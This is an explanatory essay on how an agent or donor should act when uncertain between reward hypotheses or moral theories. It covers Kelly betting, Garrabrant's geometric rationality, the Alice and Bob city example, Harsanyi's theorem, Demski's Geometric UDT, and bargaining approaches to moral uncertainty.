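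Bell and Cover prove that, for a single decision, no rival can do better than break even against the strategy. But this result matters only to an agent that wants to outdo a rival and can gamble with its budget first. An agent trying to do what its designer wanted has no rival and would gain nothing from the initial gamble.

### When repetition does help

The law of large numbers applies to repeated independent draws, and one way to get them is to serve many people with independent objectives. Suppose an assistant has a separate unit of budget for each of 100 customers. Each customer has a 60 per cent chance of valuing only A and a 40 per cent chance of valuing only B, by the same amount. If rewards add up across customers, spending everything on A beats splitting every budget whenever more than 50 customers value A, which has a probability of about 97 per cent. The law of large numbers therefore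 applies across customers, but it favours maximising expected reward.

Maximizing the expected logarithm gives the fastest growth only if the rewards also compound, as they do for a workshop that reinvests its takings. Suppose the assistant served one customer at a time, used each customer's reward as the budget for the next, and doubled any money it spent on the right project. It would then be betting on the 60/40 coin, and splitting every budget 60/40 would give the fastest long-run growth. But the assistant can spend one customer's reward on the next only if the rewards share a currency, so the growth argument applies where there is least need for a rule that works without a common scale.

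If a company deploys a million robots that share one uncertain reward function, they are all right or all wrong together, so the extra copies do not provide independent draws. If every robot works on A, there is still a 40 per cent chance that the whole fleet earns nothing. The company could assign 600,000 robots to A and 400,000 to B, but this is the same 60/40 split as before and lowers expected reward by the same amount.

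### Diminishing returns

An agent that maximises expected reward puts all its money in one project here because each unit earns as much as the last. In practice, the first units usually go to the best opportunities, and later ones achieve less. Suppose A earns √x under hypothesis 1 and B earns v√(1 − x) under hypothesis 2. Expected reward is now highest when

0.6/√x = 0.4v/√(1 − x), so x = 9/(9 + 4v²)

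and the agent always spends something on both projects. If reward instead rises with the logarithm of spending, the best share for A is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4v). The table compares these shares with those for constant returns and for the expected logarithm of reward.

| Rule and returns | v = 0.1 | v = 1 | v = 1.5 | v = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, constant returns | 100% | 100% | any | 0 |
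| Expected reward, square-root returns | 99.6% | 69% | 50% | 2% |
| Expected reward, logarithmic returns | 94% | 60% | 50% | 13% |
| Expected logarithm of reward, constant or square-root returns | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

At v = 1 with square-root returns, the agent that maximises expected reward spends 69 per cent of its budget on A and expects to earn 0.721. A 60/40 split would earn 0.718 on average, so the two rules perform almost equally well. At v = 10, the best split earns 4.04 on average and the 60/40 split earns 2.99. An observer could not tell which rule an agent was following without seeing how its split responded to a change in v.

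Someone who feels that the agent should split its budget may therefore be thinking of projects with diminishing returns. If so, the right fix is to include those returns in the reward functions, as one would correct a mistaken probability. The agent will then diversify where that helps most, and it will still take into account how much is at stake.

However, diminishing returns give a small agent little reason to diversify. Suppose other people have already spent 100 units on each project. The agent's one unit then raises the reward from √100 to at most √101 under hypothesis 1, and from v√100 to at most v√101 under hypothesis 2. To maximise expected reward, the agent should divide its unit only if v is between about 1.49 and 1.51. Otherwise it should spend the whole unit on one project and rely on other people's spending for diversification.

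## A couple choosing a city

Even an agent whose returns don't diminish might have a reason to divide its budget. The AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, defends a rule for acting on behalf of several parties who want different things. First calculate the ordinary expected value of each party's utility. Then take the geometric mean of the results, giving party i a weight of pᵢ:

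∏ᵢ (E[Uᵢ])^pᵢ

If the parties are reward hypotheses and the weights are credences, maximising this is the same as maximising Σᵢ pᵢ log Vᵢ(π), the credence-weighted average of the logarithm of expected reward under each hypothesis. The introduction to Garrabrant's posts, *Geometric Rationality*, uses that name for a family of methods that maximise a geometric mean. The family includes Kelly betting and Thompson sampling, in which an agent takes each action with the probability that it is the best one.

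Garrabrant's main argument for the geometric mean is that it needs no scale for each person's utility, only a weight and a zero point. Garrabrant finds the scale the hardest of the three to justify. Maximising the group's average utility needs weights and scales, and making the worst-off person as well off as possible needs zero points and scales. These two rules also let one person determine the choice. Cookie Monster may get so much utility from each cookie that maximising the average means giving him nearly everything. Oscar the Grouch may enjoy everything so little that he is always the worst off, so the second rule always puts him first.

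### A share for each possible self

Garrabrant applies the same idea to one person making a bet. Suppose someone has $100 and can bet at even money on a coin with a 60 per cent chance of heads. After the toss there will be either a self who sees heads or a self who sees tails. A dollar held by the heads self adds 1.5 times as much to expected wealth as a dollar held by the tails self, so the person maximises expected wealth by betting everything on heads. Garrabrant sees this as taking money from the tails self. He suggests that each possible self owns a share of the money equal to its probability. The heads self bets its $60 on heads and the tails self bets its $40 on tails. The net bet is $20 on heads, which is the Kelly bet.

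If a winning dollar earns only 95 cents, separate bets waste money. They leave the heads self with $117 and the tails self with $78, while a single bet of $17.89 on heads would leave the heads self with the same $117 and the tails self with $82.11. Garrabrant therefore has the two selves bargain over the bet. Each self's utility is its wealth, the zero point is having no money, and the weights are the probabilities. The selves then maximise the expected logarithm of wealth by agreeing to bet $17.89 on heads.

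Sharing control in this way also means that it doesn't matter whether a group is treated as one bettor or several. Suppose a friend with $100 thinks the same coin has a 90 per cent chance of tails and bets $80 on tails at even money. Combined with the first bettor's $20 on heads, that makes a net bet of $60 on tails. A third person, who has $200 and gives the two opinions equal weight, puts the chance of tails at 65 per cent and also bets $60 on tails. If all three maximised expected wealth instead, the first two would bet $100 each on opposite sides and cancel out, while the third would bet $200 on tails. If the coin lands heads, the first two Kelly bettors end up with $120 and $20, a ratio of six to one. A Bayesian who started with equal credence in the two opinions would update to the same ratio.

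This argument doesn't depend on repeated bets, so it could apply to an agent that chooses only once. But it relies on a claim about ownership that a bettor can reject. Only one of the two selves will ever exist, and whichever one it is will be the person who owns the $100 now. Samuelson's investor Tom, who prefers to bet 38.5 per cent, could say that he is risking his own money and robbing nobody.

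The argument also assumes that each self's utility is linear in money. If utility were instead the logarithm of one dollar plus wealth, bargaining would apply a second logarithm. This would count the bettor's caution twice and reduce the best even-money bet to about $17.

### Alice and Bob

Garrabrant's best-known example involves two people who both exist. Alice and Bob are a married couple deciding where to live for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if these were the only options they would move to Boston. But Bob may get a job offer in California. He would like living there much more than in either city, and Alice would like it about as much as Boston. They think there is an 80 per cent chance of the offer and will certainly go if it comes. They have to decide where to go if it doesn't.

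Garrabrant gives no figures, but suppose Alice's utility is 3 in Atlanta and 2 in Boston or California, while Bob's is 2 in Atlanta, 5 in Boston and 10 in California. The table gives each person's expected utility and the geometric mean with equal weights.

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 2 | 2.45 |
| Boston | 2 | 5 | 3.16 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.4 | 4.30 |
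| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 9 | 4.24 |

The couple prefer Boston to Atlanta when California is not a possibility. The last two plans mix the same 80 per cent chance of California into both options. Under Independence, this should not change which one they prefer, but they prefer the plan with Atlanta.

The reversal happens because the geometric mean responds to percentage changes. Without California, choosing Atlanta over Boston raises Alice's utility by 50 per cent and lowers Bob's by 60 per cent. With an 80 per cent chance of California, choosing Atlanta as the fallback raises Alice's expected utility by 10 per cent and lowers Bob's by only about 7 per cent, because he already expects so much utility from California.

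With these figures, the preference reverses when the chance of California rises above 50 per cent. At exactly 50 per cent, the two fallbacks are equally good, with a geometric mean of 3.87, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them is better, at 3.90. An agent that maximises expected utility can never strictly prefer a lottery to every one of its possible outcomes.

Garrabrant proves that one can always rescale people's utilities so that the plan with the highest geometric mean also has the highest average and is best for the worst-off person. Here one divides Alice's utility by 2.2 and Bob's by 8.4, so that the Atlanta plan gives each of them exactly 1. The Boston plan gives Alice about 0.91 and Bob 1.07, so its average is lower and its worst-off person does worse. In these units, one point of Alice's original utility counts for about 3.8 points of Bob's. If California were not a possibility,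 it would count for only 2.5. The couple prefer Atlanta only when this exchange rate is above 3, so their choice between Atlanta and Boston depends on whether California is possible, which violates Independence.

### Keeping to the plan

A bookmaker could try to exploit the couple. They choose the plan with Atlanta as the fallback, and then the job offer doesn't come. The bookmaker now offers to let them switch to Boston for a penny. If they compare the two cities afresh, they prefer Boston and pay. Both are then slightly worse off than if they had planned on Boston from the start, which would have been free.

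Garrabrant replies that the couple would refuse the trade. They chose a policy for both cases, and Bob's good prospects in California still count in the policy's favour after the offer fails. An agent that keeps to the best policy instead of reconsidering each time it learns something is called updateless. Garrabrant then imagines that the couple accept a job in California without discussing a fallback. The job disappears overnight, and they move to Atlanta because they would have agreed to do so if they had thought about it.

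*On The Independence Axiom* connects this reply to a theorem Peter Hammond published in 1988. He showed that an agent must satisfy Independence if it always carries out its plans and if its choice at each point depends only on what can still happen. An agent that gives up the second condition can violate Independence and still avoid the bookmaker's trap. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice.

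In the comments, Elliott Thornley raises a dilemma from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. When the time comes to carry out the plan, either the agent would rather do something else and so acts against its own preferences, or its preferences have changed to fit the plan and it is no longer defending the original ones. Alice and Bob could answer that their preference was always between whole plans and has not changed. That makes them consistent, but it doesn't show that the preference is a good one, since Bob ends up with 2 instead of 5 to make up for good luck he never had.

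He may have other reasons to go along with the plan. If he promised Alice that they would move to Atlanta, breaking his word would upset her, so he is now choosing between Atlanta and Boston with an unhappy wife. An ordinary maximiser of expected utility could choose Atlanta for the same reason. Most people's sympathy for the plan probably comes partly from the promise, so the married couple is a poor test of the theory.

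### Other explanations of their choice

One commenter suggested including the job offer in the description of the outcomes. The couple could have a single utility function that follows Bob's preferences if the offer comes and Alice's if it doesn't. They would then choose California or Atlanta, as before, without violating Independence.

This reproduces their decision but not the rule behind it. Under such a utility function, Atlanta is the better fallback whether the chance of the offer was 80 per cent or 10 per cent, but Alice and Bob would choose Boston at 10 per cent. The function could reproduce that choice only if the outcomes included the probability itself, as in "Atlanta, after an 80 per cent chance of California". *On The Independence Axiom* objects that no behaviour could violate the axiom if outcomes were described in this much detail. The objection is fair, although a couple who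 really do care about how likely the offer was can reasonably count that among the things they value.

Other commenters proposed compensation. Suppose Alice and Bob can transfer utility one to one. They could choose Boston as the fallback and agree that Bob will give Alice 2 units if they move there. Her expected utility is then 2.4 and his is 8.6, so both do better than under the Atlanta plan. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* makes a similar point about two people dividing tokens that are worth more to one of them. An equal split looks fair only if we forget that the person who wants the tokens more could take them all and compensate the other.

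Garrabrant agrees that a couple who can make transfers at a fixed rate should maximise the sum of their utilities and then compensate whoever loses out. He chose a large, lifelong decision as his example because adequate compensation for it might be impossible. The same problem usually arises with reward hypotheses. If hypothesis 1 is true, an agent can't use its success to make up for what it would have failed to do under hypothesis 2, unless someone offers it a bet on which one is true.

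### Harsanyi's theorem

The most general objection comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. It concerns a group whose members agree on the probabilities, and it has three premises:

1. Each member's preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.
2. The group's preferences satisfy them too.
3. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. If some members prefer one lottery and nobody prefers the other, the group prefers it.

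The group therefore maximises the expected value of a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with fixed positive weights. Let Alice's weight be w and Bob's be 1. Boston beats Atlanta if 2w + 5 is greater than 3w + 2, which means w is below 3. Adding an 80 per cent chance of California multiplies both cities' totals by 0.2 and then adds the same amount to each, so no value of w can make Boston the better city and Atlanta the better fallback.

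Garrabrant accepts the first and third premises but rejects the second, so the theorem doesn't refute him. It does imply that anyone who, like him, wants a group to respect unanimous preferences without maximising a weighted sum must let the group violate one of the axioms. One critic concludes that the geometric mean is a way of making collective decisions and that calling its results the couple's preferences only causes confusion. That description would suit a couple, who might well want a fair procedure, better than a single agent, which doesn't need to be fair to its hypotheses.

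The theorem doesn't determine the weights, however, so an agent with two reward hypotheses still needs an exchange rate between them.

### Which uncertainty goes inside

In Garrabrant's example of the couple, Bob with the job offer and Bob without it are one party, so the rule takes an ordinary average over whether he gets the offer. Garrabrant's coin bet differs because the self who sees heads and the self who sees tails are separate parties, so the rule takes the geometric mean over the result of the toss.

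If the couple treated the offer the way the bettor treats the coin, there would be four parties: an Alice and a Bob who get the offer, and an Alice and a Bob who don't. The fallback would affect only the pair without the offer, who would choose Boston however likely the offer was, and the couple would satisfy Independence. If the bettor treated the coin the way the couple treats the offer, the bettor would be a single party with utility linear in money and would bet all $100 on heads. Both of the theory's distinctive results therefore depend on first deciding who counts as a separate party.

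Garrabrant warns against making the parties too small. Suppose an agent has ten goals with equal weights and can pursue only one. If each goal is a separate party and earns nothing unless the agent pursues it, the geometric mean is highest when the agent picks each goal with 10 per cent probability, even if one offers a thousand times the reward of another. For an agent with several reward hypotheses, it seems natural to make each hypothesis a party and take an ordinary average over everything else, but that doesn't settle how finely to divide the hypotheses.

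### Tossing a coin instead of splitting

The order of the logarithm and the expectation also determines whether an agent can replace a split with a gamble. In the earlier budget problem with v equal to 1, the agent split its budget 60/40 between projects A and B. Suppose it instead tosses a weighted coin and spends the whole budget on A with probability 0.6 or on B with probability 0.4. Its expected reward is 0.6 under hypothesis 1 and 0.4 under hypothesis 2, exactly as with the split. Under Garrabrant's rule, both options have a geometric mean of 0.51:

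0.6 log E[V₁] + 0.4 log E[V₂] = 0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4

If the agent applies the logarithm to the reward it actually receives, the coin toss has an expected logarithm of minus infinity under hypothesis 1, because there is a 40 per cent chance that the agent spends everything on B and earns nothing.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think that indifference between the split and the coin toss counts against the geometric mean. People who want to split a donation between two causes would not generally be just as happy to let a weighted coin decide where all of it goes. If many donors tossed their own coins, the total would be roughly split, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider that an answer to a different problem, about coordination. Their objection is strong because the split appeals to people who want safety, and the coin toss leaves a 48 per cent chance of achieving nothing, compared with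 40 per cent for spending everything on A.

The coin toss also requires the agent to keep to its plan. Once the coin has landed on A, spending everything on A has a geometric mean of zero, because it earns nothing under hypothesis 2. An agent that reassessed its options after each toss would always want to toss again, so it would never spend the money.

The other order also has a problem. Harwood's *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics* discusses a choice devised by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which 1,000 people are in danger. Option A saves one of them, chosen at random, and option B has a 1 per cent chance of saving everyone. All 1,000 would vote for B, because it gives each person a 1 per cent chance of survival, compared with 0.1 per cent under A. But the geometric mean of the number of lives saved is 1 for A and zero for B, because B may save nobody. Harwood, who generally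 favours geometric averaging, accepts that the case is a powerful reason to use the ordinary average in some situations. Garrabrant's rule chooses B because it calculates each person's chance of survival first.

### Zero and negative rewards

An agent that takes the logarithm of the reward it receives can violate Continuity. For example, it will choose a guaranteed reward of 1 over a gamble that yields 1,000 but has any chance, however small, of yielding nothing.

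Independence also fails at zero, since mixing a chance of zero into two different lotteries makes both worthless. One fix is to choose the lottery with the lowest chance of zero and use the geometric mean of the other outcomes only to break ties. This restores Independence but still violates Continuity, because the agent would give up any reward to avoid the slightest extra risk of zero.

Garrabrant's rule does the opposite. It satisfies Continuity because even a small chance of a positive reward gives a hypothesis a positive expected reward, and the geometric mean changes smoothly as that chance grows. It violates Independence even when every reward is well above zero, as in Alice and Bob's case.

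Kelly betting on wealth, by contrast, satisfies all four axioms wherever the logarithm of wealth is finite. *Expected Utility, Geometric Utility, and Other Equivalent Representations* (StrivingForLegibility, 2024) shows more generally that maximising a single geometric mean is equivalent to maximising expected utility with a different utility function. A commenter on *should we maximize the geometric expectation of utility* objects to the phrase "geometric expectation of utility", because utility is by definition the quantity whose ordinary expectation an agent's choices maximise. Neither point applies to Garrabrant's full rule, which uses both geometric and ordinary averages, one inside the other.

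*On The Independence Axiom* nevertheless presents ergodicity economics as a sensible way to violate Independence. It argues that an agent dislikes unknown odds because the growth rate at a given stake is a concave function of the probability of winning, so averaging over several possible probabilities lowers the growth rate. But the formula it gives, which is for a coin bettor, is linear in that probability when the stake is fixed. Independence requires linearity in probabilities, so the example supports the axiom.

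Negative rewards are a problem for both orders. The geometric mean of −1 and 4 is not a real number. The product of two negative rewards is positive, so an agent that multiplied them would prefer −10 and −10 to 1 and 1. One can exclude every option that gives some party a negative reward, but then the rule can't choose between a small harm and a large one. Commenters on *The Geometric Expectation*, another of Garrabrant's posts, point out that adding a constant to every reward doesn't solve the problem either, because the logarithm is sensitive to the zero point. Garrabrant mostly has in mind quantities such as money, which have a natural zero.

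### Later versions

A December 2025 attempt to unpack the theory built it up from agents that bargain with one another. It treated Alice and Bob's plan as wise, but found that bargaining does not combine as neatly as betting, because the outcome can depend on how the agents are grouped. Suppose two societies each have two members. Option 1 gives each member of the first society a gain of 2 and each member of the second a gain of 3. Option 2 gives the first society's members gains of 3 and 2, and the second's gains of 2 each. If all four bargain together, they choose option 1, because the product of their gains is 36, compared with 24 for option 2. Suppose instead that the societies bargain with each other, and each scores an option by the product of its own members' gains. Without a deal, the first could score 3 and the second would score nothing. Option 1 is then worth (4 − 3) × 9 = 9 and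 option 2 is worth (6 − 3) × 4 = 12, so they choose option 2.

Demski's proposal in *Geometric UDT* deals directly with uncertainty about objectives. Suppose an AI thinks it equally likely that people value puppies or rainbows, and will soon find out which. Filling the universe with puppies is worth 90 if people value puppies, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. The AI gets the highest expected reward, 95, by making whichever one people turn out to value.

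Now suppose that, under each hypothesis, the AI is also rewarded for what it would have done if the other hypothesis had been true. Always making rainbows is then worth 200 if people value rainbows and nothing if they value puppies, for an average of 100. Making what people value still averages 95. An updateless AI that maximises expected reward will therefore make rainbows even after learning that people wanted puppies.

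Demski instead treats the choice as a bargain between the hypotheses. The baseline is what would happen if the AI simply acted on the evidence. A hypothesis's gain is the improvement over that baseline by its own values, and the AI maximises the product of the gains. In this example, no deal improves on the baseline for both hypotheses, so the AI makes what people turn out to value. One commenter asked why the AI shouldn't make rainbows, since both hypotheses give the two possible worlds equal weight and rainbows are worth more. Demski answered that if people's true values are about puppies, making rainbows would be an avoidable catastrophe for them.

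Demski also says that this proposal, unlike Garrabrant's, satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, because the policy it selects maximises expected reward for some set of credences. But Alice and Bob's plan also maximises a weighted sum of their utilities for the right weights. In both cases the bargain determines the weights, and they can change when the options do. Also, under this proposal, if one hypothesis is the exact opposite of another, any gain for one is a loss for the other, so the product can never rise above zero and the AI has no reason to accept a deal that would benefit all the remaining hypotheses.

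## A donor torn between moral theories

Demski's AI has to bargain between hypotheses about what people value. Someone who doesn't know what morality requires has a similar problem, which philosophers call moral uncertainty. A donor may know what each charity achieves and still not know how much an animal's suffering matters compared with a child's. Each moral theory the donor finds plausible ranks the options differently, just as each reward hypothesis does for an agent. One of the rules philosophers have proposed for combining such rankings is equivalent to maximising an expected logarithm.

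### Expected choiceworthiness

An option's choiceworthiness under a moral theory is the strength of one's reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. Its expected choiceworthiness is the average across theories, weighted by one's credence in each. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that people should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. This rule is the moral counterpart of maximising expected reward.

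They think that moral and factual doubts call for the same rule. In one of their cases, Sophie would never eat an animal that was a person, but she isn't sure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell if her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which experiences make something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken. The fact that moral truths never change doesn't matter either. Someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of π should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is 7. Repeating the bet wouldn't change the digit, so this case for expected value doesn't depend on the long run.

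A simpler rule is to follow whichever theory has the highest credence, but then the answer depends on how the theories are divided. If Sophie has 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 40 per cent in a rival, she follows utilitarianism. If she then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each 30 per cent, she has to follow the rival, even if both versions recommend the same act.

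Calculating expected choiceworthiness requires a common unit, which moral theories rarely provide. Total utilitarians want the largest sum of wellbeing, while average utilitarians want the highest average. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* shows that the conversion between the two can determine which theory guides a donor's choices. If the donor assumes that the stakes are equal under both theories in a world with one person, then in a world of billions they are far higher under total utilitarianism, which determines nearly every choice even if the donor has little credence in it. If the donor instead assumes that the stakes are equal in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism determines nearly every choice.

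The same paper proposes rescaling the theories until their values are equally spread out, so that theories with equal credence have equal influence. The range from best to worst is a poor measure of spread. Suppose Sophie has 1 per cent credence that lying is absolutely wrong, and 99 per cent in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. If the ranges are made equal, a lie under the first theory is as bad as the largest possible loss under the second. Under this scaling, she shouldn't lie to a murderer even to save her family. The paper tentatively recommends equalising the variance instead, which depends on all the options and not just the best and worst.

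The other standard problem is fanaticism. The stakes in the earlier case of insect suffering were enormous but finite, whereas some theories forbid certain acts whatever the consequences. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that does someone slight harm. He is almost certain that he should, but has 1 per cent credence in a theory that forbids all lies. If that theory treats the lie as infinitely bad, the lie's expected choiceworthiness is minus infinity. Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which letting the ten die is infinitely bad, and then the rule can't rank his options.

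MacAskill and colleagues reply that the possibility of an infinitely good heaven causes the same trouble for ordinary expected value. They also suggest treating absolute prohibitions as rankings without numbers. The first reply is a fair defence of the analogy between moral and factual doubt, but it doesn't tell Doug what to do.

### Theories as bargainers

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the theories as parties to a negotiation. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proved that only one solution to a bargaining problem meets four conditions. The parties' units make no difference. No other option is better for one party and at least as good for the rest. Parties in identical positions gain equally. Removing an option that the parties would not have chosen changes nothing. The solution is to maximise the product of the parties' gains. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a version with unequal weights:

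∏ᵢ (uᵢ(a) − dᵢ)^pᵢ

Here uᵢ(a) is the expected value of option a if theory i is true, pᵢ is the credence in that theory, and dᵢ is the value under theory i of the disagreement point, which is what happens if the parties fail to agree. An option is eligible only if it is at least as good as the disagreement point under every theory. Taking the logarithm of the product gives

Σᵢ pᵢ log(uᵢ(a) − dᵢ)

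which is highest for the same option. This is Garrabrant's rule, the expected logarithm of an expected value, with the disagreement point as the zero point. Dividing a theory into two identical versions has no effect, since x^0.3 × x^0.3 = x^0.6.

In a real negotiation, the disagreement point is what happens if talks break down. Moral theories don't negotiate, so the donor has to choose a disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate the difficulty using the example of Abdullah, who runs a grant programme and has four applications. He is unsure whether all sentient creatures matter or only humans.

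| Application | All sentient creatures matter | Only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a local disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

If Abdullah has equal credence in the two theories, the candidate disagreement points lead to these choices:

| Disagreement point | Gains measured from | Choice |
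|---|---|---|
| Worst value among all four applications | −50 and 0 | Cash transfers |
| Worst value among the first three | 10 and 0 | Disease eradication |
| A lottery over which theory decides | 15 and 5 | Eradication with probability 7/9, leaflets with probability 2/9 |
| Doing nothing, if worth 0 under both | 0 and 0 | Disease eradication |

Like project D in the earlier budget problem, the rat study is an option nobody would choose, but including it can still change which of the others Abdullah funds. Measured from −50, the first three applications bring gains of 60, 70 and 65 under the first theory. These gains are so close in percentage terms that the second theory's preference for cash transfers determines his choice. He also switches from eradication to cash transfers under expected choiceworthiness if he equalises the theories' ranges or standard deviations across all four applications.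 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's remedy of ignoring such options works under either rule, so they rate the two rules about equal on this point.

### Bad luck and the wrong theory

Another of their examples separates the risk of bad luck from the risk of following the wrong theory. It has two theories and two possible states of the world, and each of the four combinations has probability 1/4.

| Option | Theory 1, state 1 | Theory 1, state 2 | Theory 2, state 1 | Theory 2, state 2 |
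|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| b | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Both options have an expected choiceworthiness of 1.5. With the disagreement point at zero, the weighted product is 1.5 for a and √2, or about 1.41, for b. (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the base-2 logarithms of these products, 0.58 and 0.5.) The bargaining rule therefore favours a, which has the same expected value under either theory.

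Yet each option gives an even chance of 2 or 1, so an agent that took the logarithm of the value it actually obtained would be indifferent between them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the preference for option a "moral risk aversion" and think it undesirable in this form. Under their rule, an option that every theory says is likely to turn out either superb or dreadful can score as well as one that every theory says is reliably decent. The rule therefore ranks splitting a donation and tossing a weighted coin for the whole sum equally.

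The preference makes more sense if the choice recurs. Suppose an agent faces it 100 times, with a fresh state each time but the same true theory throughout. Always choosing a brings a total of about 150 under either theory, with a standard deviation of 5. Always choosing b brings 200 under one theory and 100 under the other. Unlike a mistaken objective, bad luck mostly averages out over the 100 choices. This gives an agent that dislikes risk to its total a reason to treat the two differently, but the reason doesn't apply to a donor who gives away a fortune only once.

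### Bargaining over one choice or two

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's second objection concerns how choices are divided into separate decisions. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory and a common-sense one.

| Jenny's plan | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense theory |
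|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support homeless people | −10 | 10 |

The donation matters 19 times as much as the killing under the utilitarian theory, and the reverse holds under the common-sense theory. If the theories bargain over both choices together, with a disagreement value of −10 for each theory, the second plan gives each a gain of 19. The first and fourth plans each leave one theory with no gain. Jenny therefore lets the two die and gives the money to reduce extinction risk, following each theory on the choice that matters more under it.

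If the theories bargain over each choice separately, they can't trade a concession on one choice for a concession on the other. With two options and equal credences, the rule recommends a fair coin toss for each choice, so all four plans are equally likely. The expected value is then 0 under both theories, whereas the second plan is worth 9 under both. There is also a one-in-four chance that Jenny kills someone and supports homeless people, which is worth −9 under both.

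Bargaining over everything together would avoid this, but every decision is part of a larger one, up to a complete plan for the rest of Jenny's life, which she can't work out. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no principled reason to stop at any smaller decision, and think a usable rule should give much the same answer however one divides a decision up.

Expected choiceworthiness passes this test if the units are fixed. In the table's units, killing the one person is better by 1 under the utilitarian theory and worse by 19 under the common-sense theory, so Jenny doesn't do it, whether or not she is also thinking about the donation. But the version that equalises spread can fail in the same way as the bargaining rule. If Jenny rescales the theories separately for each choice, the 1 and the 19 become equal, and with equal credence in the theories the choice is a tie. With 60 per cent credence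 in the utilitarian theory, she would kill the one person and reduce extinction risk. If she rescaled once for both choices together, she would let the two die.

*Statistical normalization methods* therefore favours setting the scale across all the decisions a person might face. Rescaling within each decision can also produce cycles, in which someone should choose A over B, B over C and C over A. And it hides that a decision about whether to lie may be momentous under a Kantian theory and trivial under a utilitarian one. The wider scale is much harder to calculate, but the paper accepts this because its aim is to describe what makes a choice correct, not to give people a procedure to follow.

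Learning can cause a similar failure. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, imagines someone with equal credence in two theories who is about to read a new argument for one of them but doesn't know which theory it will support. The argument will raise their credence in that theory to 60 per cent. They will then choose between a bold option, worth 5 under the newly favoured theory and 1 under the other, and a cautious option, worth 4 under both.

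Someone who follows their favourite theory will take the bold option whatever they read. Before they read the argument, this plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 under either theory, while always being cautious has an expected value of 4, so their plan is worse whichever theory is true. Gustafsson argues that the problem extends to other rules that avoid comparing units across theories, including variance normalisation. Bargaining after reading the argument is also worse than always being cautious, because it leads to the bold option with probability 0.6, for an expected value of 3.64. Bargaining beforehand over the whole plan selects caution, and so does maximising expected choiceworthiness with the units as given.

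In their 2019 working paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. They used the version that equalises spread as their benchmark, and thought concern about fanaticism was the best reason to disagree. In the version published in 2024, they call it an open question which approach is better. The later verdict is easier to defend, because the problem of separate choices counts against bargaining only if expected choiceworthiness has a scale that stays fixed from one choice to the next.

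### Giving in proportion to credence

Many donors who are unsure what matters most divide their money. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend this practice and mention Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has allocated billions of dollars among different "worldviews". In their main example, Torn Up, Jane is giving away her fortune. Under one theory she should fund deworming pills for distant children, and under another she should fund local soup kitchens. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant think she should give each cause a share equal to her credence in the theory that recommends it.

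Maximising expected choiceworthiness rarely supports splitting a donation in proportion to credence, because it favours a single project whenever each dollar does as much good as the last. Suppose Jane has credence 0.6 in a theory on which a dollar does five times as much good in deworming as in soup kitchens, and 0.4 in a theory on which the reverse is true. To maximise expected choiceworthiness, she should give everything to deworming. A 60/40 split would have about 9 per cent less expected choiceworthiness.

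Kaczmarek and colleagues also describe two cases in which dividing resources by credence goes badly wrong. In Mining Safari, floodwater threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking either shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others. The decision-maker has equal credence in Peter Singer's view that all the animals count equally and Shelly Kagan's view that some count for more than others, which the example represents by counting a canary as a quarter of a giraffe.

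| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both shafts | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the bricks between the shafts washes debris into both and kills every animal, which is the worst result on either view.

In Procreation, Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, on which creating anyone is wrong. She can divide her savings among a fertility charity, a contraception charity and malaria nets. Malaria nets have some value under both theories, though less than the charity each theory ranks highest. Let f, c and m be the shares that go to fertility, contraception and malaria. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest values of 10f − 10c + 3m under total utilitarianism and −10f + 10c + 3m under anti-natalism. Splitting the money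 equally between fertility and contraception is worth 0 under both theories because the effects cancel out, while giving it all to malaria nets is worth 3 under both.

To handle these cases, they imagine a market. Each theory has a representative who owns a share of the money equal to the donor's credence in the theory. The representatives may spend their shares as they like, or make any deal that benefits them all. Two of the three philosophers had worked on similar ideas before, Plant in *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) and Lloyd in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*.

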